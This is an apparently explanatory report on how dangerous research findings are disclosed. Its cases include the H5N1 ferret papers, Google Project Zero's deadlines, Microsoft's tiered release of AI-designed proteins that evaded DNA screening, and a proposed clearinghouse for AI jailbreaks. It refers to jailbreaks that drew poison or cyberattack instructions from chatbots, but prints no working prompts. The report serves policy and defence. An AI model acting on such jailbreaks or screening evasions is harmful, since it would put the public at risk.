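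A state has a better claim than a company to restrict research, because it can act for the public and may know about threats that researchers don't. But it can also be wrong in ways that outsiders can't detect. Foreign researchers have no vote in that state, and the systems they want to protect may matter little to it, though a Chinese hospital has as good a claim as an American one to look for flaws in its own software. A participant in a discussion reported by Global Times called China's limited access to the leading foreign models a new technological chokepoint.

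State restrictions are therefore easiest to defend when the research could cause mass deaths, no quick repair exists and few people can do the research. Work on pandemic viruses comes closest to meeting all three conditions.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely infected people and did not pass easily between them. The experiments suggested this could change. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

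The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, but the security review began only when the papers were nearly ready for publication. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) recounts that White House security staff saw the papers and raised concerns with the health department, which consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Ehrlich, a retired judge, served on the board.

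In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) show that this was only advice. The health department agreed with it and passed it to the authors and editors, who were legally free to ignore it. Board members wrote that the recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences. They also worried that other laboratories would repeat the work unsafely, although *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this as a secondary concern.

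The plan was to give the full details privately to people who needed them, such as officials watching for dangerous strains. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 participants, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They found that no system for sharing the details existed and that nobody could set one up quickly. Some also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. The group concluded that partial publication would not work for these papers and preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

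The affected countries had a particular claim to the results. The researchers had obtained their virus samples through a WHO network. Under an agreement WHO members adopted in May 2011, countries were to share samples and receive a share of the benefits. Keeping the details in a few rich countries would have excluded people who lived with the virus and whose governments were expected to supply samples.

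At the end of March the board considered revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. The two sides disagreed about the facts:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's data? | Apparently not, because the altered virus did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, directly |
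| Would the data help monitor the virus? | Possibly, and withholding them could damage international cooperation | Not soon, because existing monitoring was too weak |

The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers appeared that year. No known attack has used them, but this is weak evidence about who was right, because the minority feared a rare catastrophe.

The dispute then moved to how the board had reached its decision. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that NIH officials had designed the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred." CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), which comes from Osterholm's own research centre, reports his view that the experts on how easily others could repeat the work had a conflict of interest because they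 did similar research. Amy Patterson of NIH replied that there was "no 'right answer'" that officials had steered the board towards, according to 660 CityNews (2012). CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that she also said Osterholm had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider the originals.

Kawaoka explained the board's change of mind differently in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, saying that members had come to understand better what the work meant for public health. Ehrlich thought secrecy had damaged the board because members who had promised confidentiality couldn't correct inaccurate leaks. She also saw a conflict of interest in letting an agency help judge research it had thought important enough to fund. In this case the officials' interest favoured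 publication, whereas the usual worry about spy agencies is that their interest favours secrecy.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this type of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. After the laboratory accidents of 2014, Epstein writes, one group of scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had objectively assessed the risks. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its benefits were hard to predict. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding some of this research, with an exception for urgent needs.

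### Terms both camps could accept

Although they voted differently, the board's majority and minority both wanted clear rules for dangerous research and a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them. People who fear dangerous discoveries and people who fear censorship could probably both accept a restriction that met four conditions.

The restriction should cover as little as possible. American rules from 2013 covered experiments expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, but not most flu research. To get health department funding, such an experiment had to address an important public-health question that no safer method could answer, and the virus had to be one that could arise naturally. Epstein considers the last requirement the most important, because a laboratory shouldn't create a threat that would otherwise be very unlikely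 to exist. An equally narrow rule for AI might cover working instructions for using a model to make a pathogen, but leave people free to test the model's safeguards and build better ones.

A restriction should also end on a fixed date unless whoever imposed it justifies it again. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for continuing. The pause worked partly because everyone knew what would end it. The 60-day flu pause shows how easily a short restriction can become a longer one, although the researchers extended it themselves.

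Someone without a stake in the answer should decide whether the restriction is justified. Ehrlich proposed a presidential commission with its own staff, budget and access to security information. The agency that had funded a project would have only a limited part in the commission's discussion of it. Disinterested experts may be hard to find in a small field, so such a panel would need members from outside it. A majority vote would prevent the most nervous member from blocking everything. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers did part of this job, though they could only advise. One of them, Yael Tauman Kalai, could say publicly that nothing had changed for real-world security, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*

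Finally, the people exposed to the danger should learn that a restriction exists, which systems or activities it covers and what they can do in the meantime. The board's first recommendation on H5N1 did this fairly well, since the public would have learned that the virus might become able to spread between people, but not how to make it do so. The December 2026 warning about encryption told people to upgrade but not which systems to upgrade first. If even a general notice would reveal the method, the independent judge should hear from someone whose job is to argue for the people who aren't told.

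For the chatbot's poison flaw, a restriction on these terms could bar testers from publishing the working prompt for 60 days. They could still look for other flaws and warn any developer whose model might share this one. Schools and other customers would learn on the first day that the safeguard had failed, and the company would have to persuade an outside panel to extend the restriction beyond 60 days.

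## Which disclosure rules reduce the harm on both sides?

A rule that researchers wait 60 days before publishing a jailbreak prompt would be unusual in AI, but software researchers have worked with fixed time limits for years. The wait gives the company some of the protection of secrecy, and knowing that the prompt will be published gives it a reason to fix the problem quickly. Other rules limit who sees the details, require researchers to report through a coordinator, or require the company itself to report.

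### Google's 90-day deadline

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers let software companies decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero instead gave every company 90 days to fix a flaw, then published the technical details whether or not there was a fix.

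Companies fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws in time, according to Project Zero (2019), which last updated its figures in July 2025. That percentage counts fixes made during a 14-day extension, available since February 2015 to companies that were nearly finished. Of the 1,927 flaws reported under this policy, companies fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. Before the extension existed, it published 35 of 204 flaws without a fix, some of them probably because a scheduled update was due a few days after the deadline.

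The record is good, but it doesn't show how much of the speed came from the deadline. Project Zero accepts that some companies fix the flaws it reports before those reported without a deadline, so other researchers' findings may wait longer. Changes in two companies' general practices are better evidence. One became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates, which helps its customers no matter who found the flaw.

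Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. Its reports usually describe one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably use a different flaw. The argument was fair when building the rest took an expert weeks, but AI has weakened it. It doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which need no further work.

Some flaws take longer than 90 days to fix, however hard the company tries. Project Zero extended its 90-day deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public 216 days after it reported them. A jailbreak that a developer can fix only by retraining a model might also need an extension.

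### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement gives the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the change was meant for companies that build on other companies' components. A phone maker, for example, has to wait for a chip maker to fix a flaw in the chip's software and then add the fix to its own update, which it can prepare for if it knows that a fix is coming.

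By 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page listed 57 closed reports from that year, with a median time to a fix of 42 days. For 46 of them, Project Zero didn't know when the fix had first reached anyone's device. The page therefore can't show whether the announcements shortened the delay as intended.

It does make slow companies easy to spot. Six reports had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Pixel phones and Android system. Google had known about two of the Pixel flaws since 17 March. Phone buyers can use that information, and it gives attackers very little.

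The same announcement would work for the chatbot's poison flaw. A school would learn that the company had a serious report to deal with and when the deadline was. The developer of the homework app would know to ask whether its older copy of the model had the same problem. Attackers already assume chatbots have jailbreaks, so they would learn almost nothing if the announcement didn't say what kind of request got through.

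### The shorter deadlines of 2026

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its disclosure rules. Previously, if a company fixed a flaw in time, the details stayed private for another 30 days while users installed the update. Now Project Zero publishes the details 90 days after the report in nearly every case, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

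Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that withholding a flaw's details for 30 days protects few people, because AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw and they can now work it out from the patch almost immediately. Silvanovich adds that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to argue with companies about whether each one is fixed.

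The new rule rewards early repairs. If a company fixes a flaw on day 20, its users have 70 days to install the update before the details become public, compared with 30 under the old rule. If the company takes until day 85, users have only 5 days.

In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic says it will shorten its disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. Other flaws will get 45 days. The company also says it will bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. It admits that some serious flaws are already past the 90-day limit and still unpublished, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may be kind to overworked volunteers, but companies will stop taking deadlines seriously if researchers often let them pass.

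A shorter deadline helps users only if it gets the flaw fixed faster. Suppose a company needs 60 days to fix a flaw under a 90-day deadline, and attackers would need a month on average to find it. Under a 30-day deadline, attackers get the details on day 30. In the exposure model, users are then better off only if the company finishes the fix by about day 53. If attackers would have needed ten months on average, the company would have to finish by about day 34. Short deadlines are therefore best for flaws that someone else would soon find.

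Companies would have to work much faster to meet a 30-day limit, since 38 of the 57 closed reports on Project Zero's page had taken longer than that. The companies that receive the most reports told Project Zero that a sudden change could make them fix its findings before more dangerous ones, or stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero is shortening the period in stages partly for this reason.

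Volunteers may find even the gradual schedule too fast. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, warned that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. The security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,000 new flaws in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Anthropic says it will send a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and agree on a manageable pace with each project. This will probably help volunteers more than an earlier deadline.

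### Tiered release: the DNA-screening study

A disclosure deadline eventually makes the details public, which is unacceptable if they could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers in a Microsoft-led study tried a different arrangement. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order would produce a dangerous protein. In late 2023, Microsoft's researchers found that AI design tools could produce altered versions of such proteins that the software missed.

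The research team in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* told the companies and organisations that could act on its findings, and worked with them confidentially for ten months to find the weaknesses and fix the software. In deciding whom to tell, the team saw little point in excluding anyone who already had the tools and knowledge to repeat the experiment within a few hours. It also took advice from Microsoft's security staff and borrowed from the way emergency response teams handle software flaws.

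The tests covered about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported:

| | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in their natural form | Software flagged nearly all | Not the target of the fixes |
| Altered versions | Thousands got through, and not every tool could detect them reliably | Software flagged 97% on average of those judged more likely to work |

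The 97% figure comes from *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. It is an average over several tools, so customers of one company may be better protected than customers of another. The researchers worked only on computers and never made the altered proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

The team published its findings in *Science* in October 2025, after the fixes were in wide use, but left out the most sensitive data and code. Researchers who want this material have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and say who they are, where they work and what they want to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into several tiers by how dangerous it is, and successful applicants sign an agreement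 with confidentiality terms.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) says the arrangement allows material to be released once the risk has fallen and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for running the arrangement. The 2012 meeting on the H5N1 papers gave up on partial publication when nobody could quickly set up a way to share the withheld parts, but Microsoft and its partners had one ready when their paper came out.

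The ten months of secrecy were still risky, since the team's own test for whom to tell assumed that some experts could repeat the work in hours. The risk was probably worth taking, because a fairly small group could repair the software, and James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who worked on the study, said that "close to zero" people had tried to make malicious proteins. But with so few attempts, there might have been no misuse anyway, so the lack of any known misuse is weak evidence for the method.

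Tiered release could work for a collection of biological jailbreaks, which independent researchers need to study but nobody should post online. Unlike a company's non-disclosure agreement, it doesn't let the company whose product failed decide who gets access. It would fail if the committee were slow or turned away good researchers from countries or institutions it didn't know. IBBIS could guard against this by publishing how many people apply, how many it accepts and how long they wait.

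### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software flaws. A researcher would prove their identity and send it a report. The organisation would grade the jailbreak against a standard that all the developers had helped to write, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers were dangerous. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo long enough for a fix. Afterwards the researcher could publish and collect a reward funded by the developers.

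The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Schools and regulators don't have these figures now.

The best evidence for reporting flaws through a coordinator comes from software, where companies patched faster when CERT/CC handled the flaw. FLARE-AI can already send AI flaw reports to CERT/CC, but developers don't have to act on them.

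A case from July 2026 shows what a coordinator would face. The security company Wiz found the same kind of flaw in six AI coding assistants and reported it to their makers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw and that two smaller companies were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability, though it had added a related warning to its product nine days before it got the report. A clearinghouse couldn't have forced Anthropic to agree, but it could have given customers an independent opinion.

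Project Zero normally shares its findings only with the company responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arguments over who should be included. This objection is weaker for jailbreaks, since several developers may each have to write their own fix. But it is still a good reason to give the working prompt only to developers whose models it affects, and to give governments only a description.

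Central organisations can also fall behind. NIST runs a national database that adds severity scores and other details to published software flaws. Its backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. Another issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that government auditors found independent evaluators gave consistent severity scores only 12% of the time. If experts disagree that often about ordinary software, a single standard won't by itself settle arguments about jailbreaks. A clearinghouse would need enough staff and a way for researchers and developers to appeal its decisions.

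### The American government's clearinghouse

An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the US Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Its job is to coordinate finding, checking and repairing software flaws in critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies. It does not handle reports of harmful chatbot answers, such as instructions for making poison.

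Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, warned in July that the clearinghouse could become something that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee". HackerOne has a commercial interest in how the government handles reports, but her worry fits what happened with Anthropic's open-source findings, where flaws were easy to find but slow to be fixed. A clearinghouse that only collected more reports would make the delays worse.

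The NSA's involvement is a further problem because the agency also uses software flaws for spying. If it sees unfixed flaws before the public does, the rules should ensure that the software's maker learns of them no later than the NSA does, and should set a deadline that the NSA can't extend by itself.

### Reporting incidents by law

All the rules so far depend on a researcher choosing to report something. Several new laws instead require companies to report what they know:

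| Law | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities | January 2028 |
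| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, for products with digital parts | 24 hours after learning that attackers are using a flaw | The EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team | September 2026 |

A voluntary code of practice replaces the AI Act's vague deadline with specific ones. Developers who signed it promise a first report within 2 days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

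The public learns little from most of these reports. California keeps them out of its public-records system, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without identifying details. The AI Act requires developers to report to officials but not to the public, and officials have to protect trade secrets in what they receive. The Cyber Resilience Act does more for people at risk, because a manufacturer also has to tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. But that law covers products, so it may not apply to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

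These laws would have made less difference to the incidents of 2026 than their deadlines imply. If a 72-hour limit had applied, OpenAI would have reported the Australian break-in almost four weeks earlier. But the break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, so it might not have counted as a critical incident under a law like California's. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report it to state officials in California or Illinois, not to the Australian agency whose server had the flaw.

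The reporting period also starts only when the company discovers the incident. In the Hugging Face case, even a 24-hour rule would have produced no report during the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. A strict deadline may make a company less eager to investigate, since it has nothing to report until it knows what happened. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent safety audit every year.

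Reporting flaws to governments also creates a risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a government body will often learn of a flaw that attackers are using before anyone has fixed it, and other attackers would have reason to steal a collection of such reports. The EU's single platform for receiving them was not running in late July, seven weeks before the reporting duty began, and companies had not been able to test it.

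It would help if these laws required a company to warn the organisation its model had harmed, as well as the government. The warning could be short and private. An anonymous summary published a year later would be of little use to Hugging Face or the Australian agency.

### Outside evaluators and the right to publish

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can learn things that no reporting law covers, such as a warning that staff ignored. But the company controls their access, so it can set conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

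Both companies were privately asking for considerable control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters, which cited two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. As late as 5 October, they wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

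| | What the company told Reuters |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, evaluators it has worked with before | They control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish |
| Anthropic, new evaluators | Anthropic reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them |
| OpenAI | It doesn't ask to approve the full text, but removes confidential information; evaluators may say whether it made major cuts |

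Anthropic's distinction is hard to defend. A new evaluator may well make more mistakes about how a model works, which is a good reason to let the company comment on the report but doesn't justify letting the company stop it. OpenAI's stated position is better, but its effect depends heavily on who decides what is confidential. One person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that their trade secrets can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

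The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that a company can influence a report without removing anything important. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said they were aware that the report could discourage developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident, and that this affected what they wrote and redacted. A formal right to publish wouldn't have removed that pressure.

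Evaluators can avoid a company's restrictions on publishing by working without its help. In July the British and American government institutes that test AI models published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, four days before its developer was due to release the weights. They had no special access, so they had no agreement with the developer that could restrict them. But evaluators who work this way can't read internal messages or find out what staff knew. When the British institute had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. The public learned of this from OpenAI's document about the model, published on the day of release. OpenAI deserves some credit for including the finding, although it also chose how to word it.

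Trade secret claims are a legal danger for evaluators. In July a federal judge in Georgia ordered a security company to take down research it had already published about an iPhone flaw. Another company claimed the research came from secrets its former contractor had seen, while the security company said its work was independent. In a safe harbor, a company usually promises not to use anti-hacking laws against a researcher, which wouldn't have helped against a trade secret claim. An evaluator with an employee's access to a company's systems would be much more exposed to such a claim.

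More than 200 researchers signed a letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that AI executives signed that month called for independent evaluation but didn't say how it should work. To protect the company's secrets without letting it hide a conclusion, a fair contract could list in advance what the company may remove, such as model weights, working jailbreaks and customers' data. The company would have perhaps 30 days to mark those passages. The evaluator would then publish the findings and say what kind of information was removed. Someone employed by neither side would settle disagreements.

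### Comparing the rules

A researcher can combine several of these rules for one flaw. For example, the researcher could send the poison prompt to affected developers through a clearinghouse, publish a notice after a week and a general description after 60 days, and otherwise share the prompt only with approved researchers.

| Rule | Who learns first | When others learn | Who can block publication |
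|---|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | Only the finder | Never, or after an attack or a leak | The finder |
| Full publication | Everyone | Immediately | Nobody in advance, though a court may order its removal |
| Fixed deadline | The system's maker | After 90 days at Project Zero, falling to 30 in 2028 | The researcher, by extending the deadline |
| Early notice | The maker gets the details | Within about a week, but only the product and dates | The researcher |
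| Tiered release | People who can repair the problem | General findings after the fix; sensitive details only on approval | The research team at first, then the access committee |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse (proposed) | Affected developers and governments | After a limited embargo | The clearinghouse, until the embargo ends |
| Incident-reporting laws | Officials, usually within 1 to 15 days | Often only in a summary, if at all | Officials, within the limits of the law |
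| Outside evaluators | The evaluator and the developer | When the evaluator's report comes out | The developer, if the contract lets it approve or redact |
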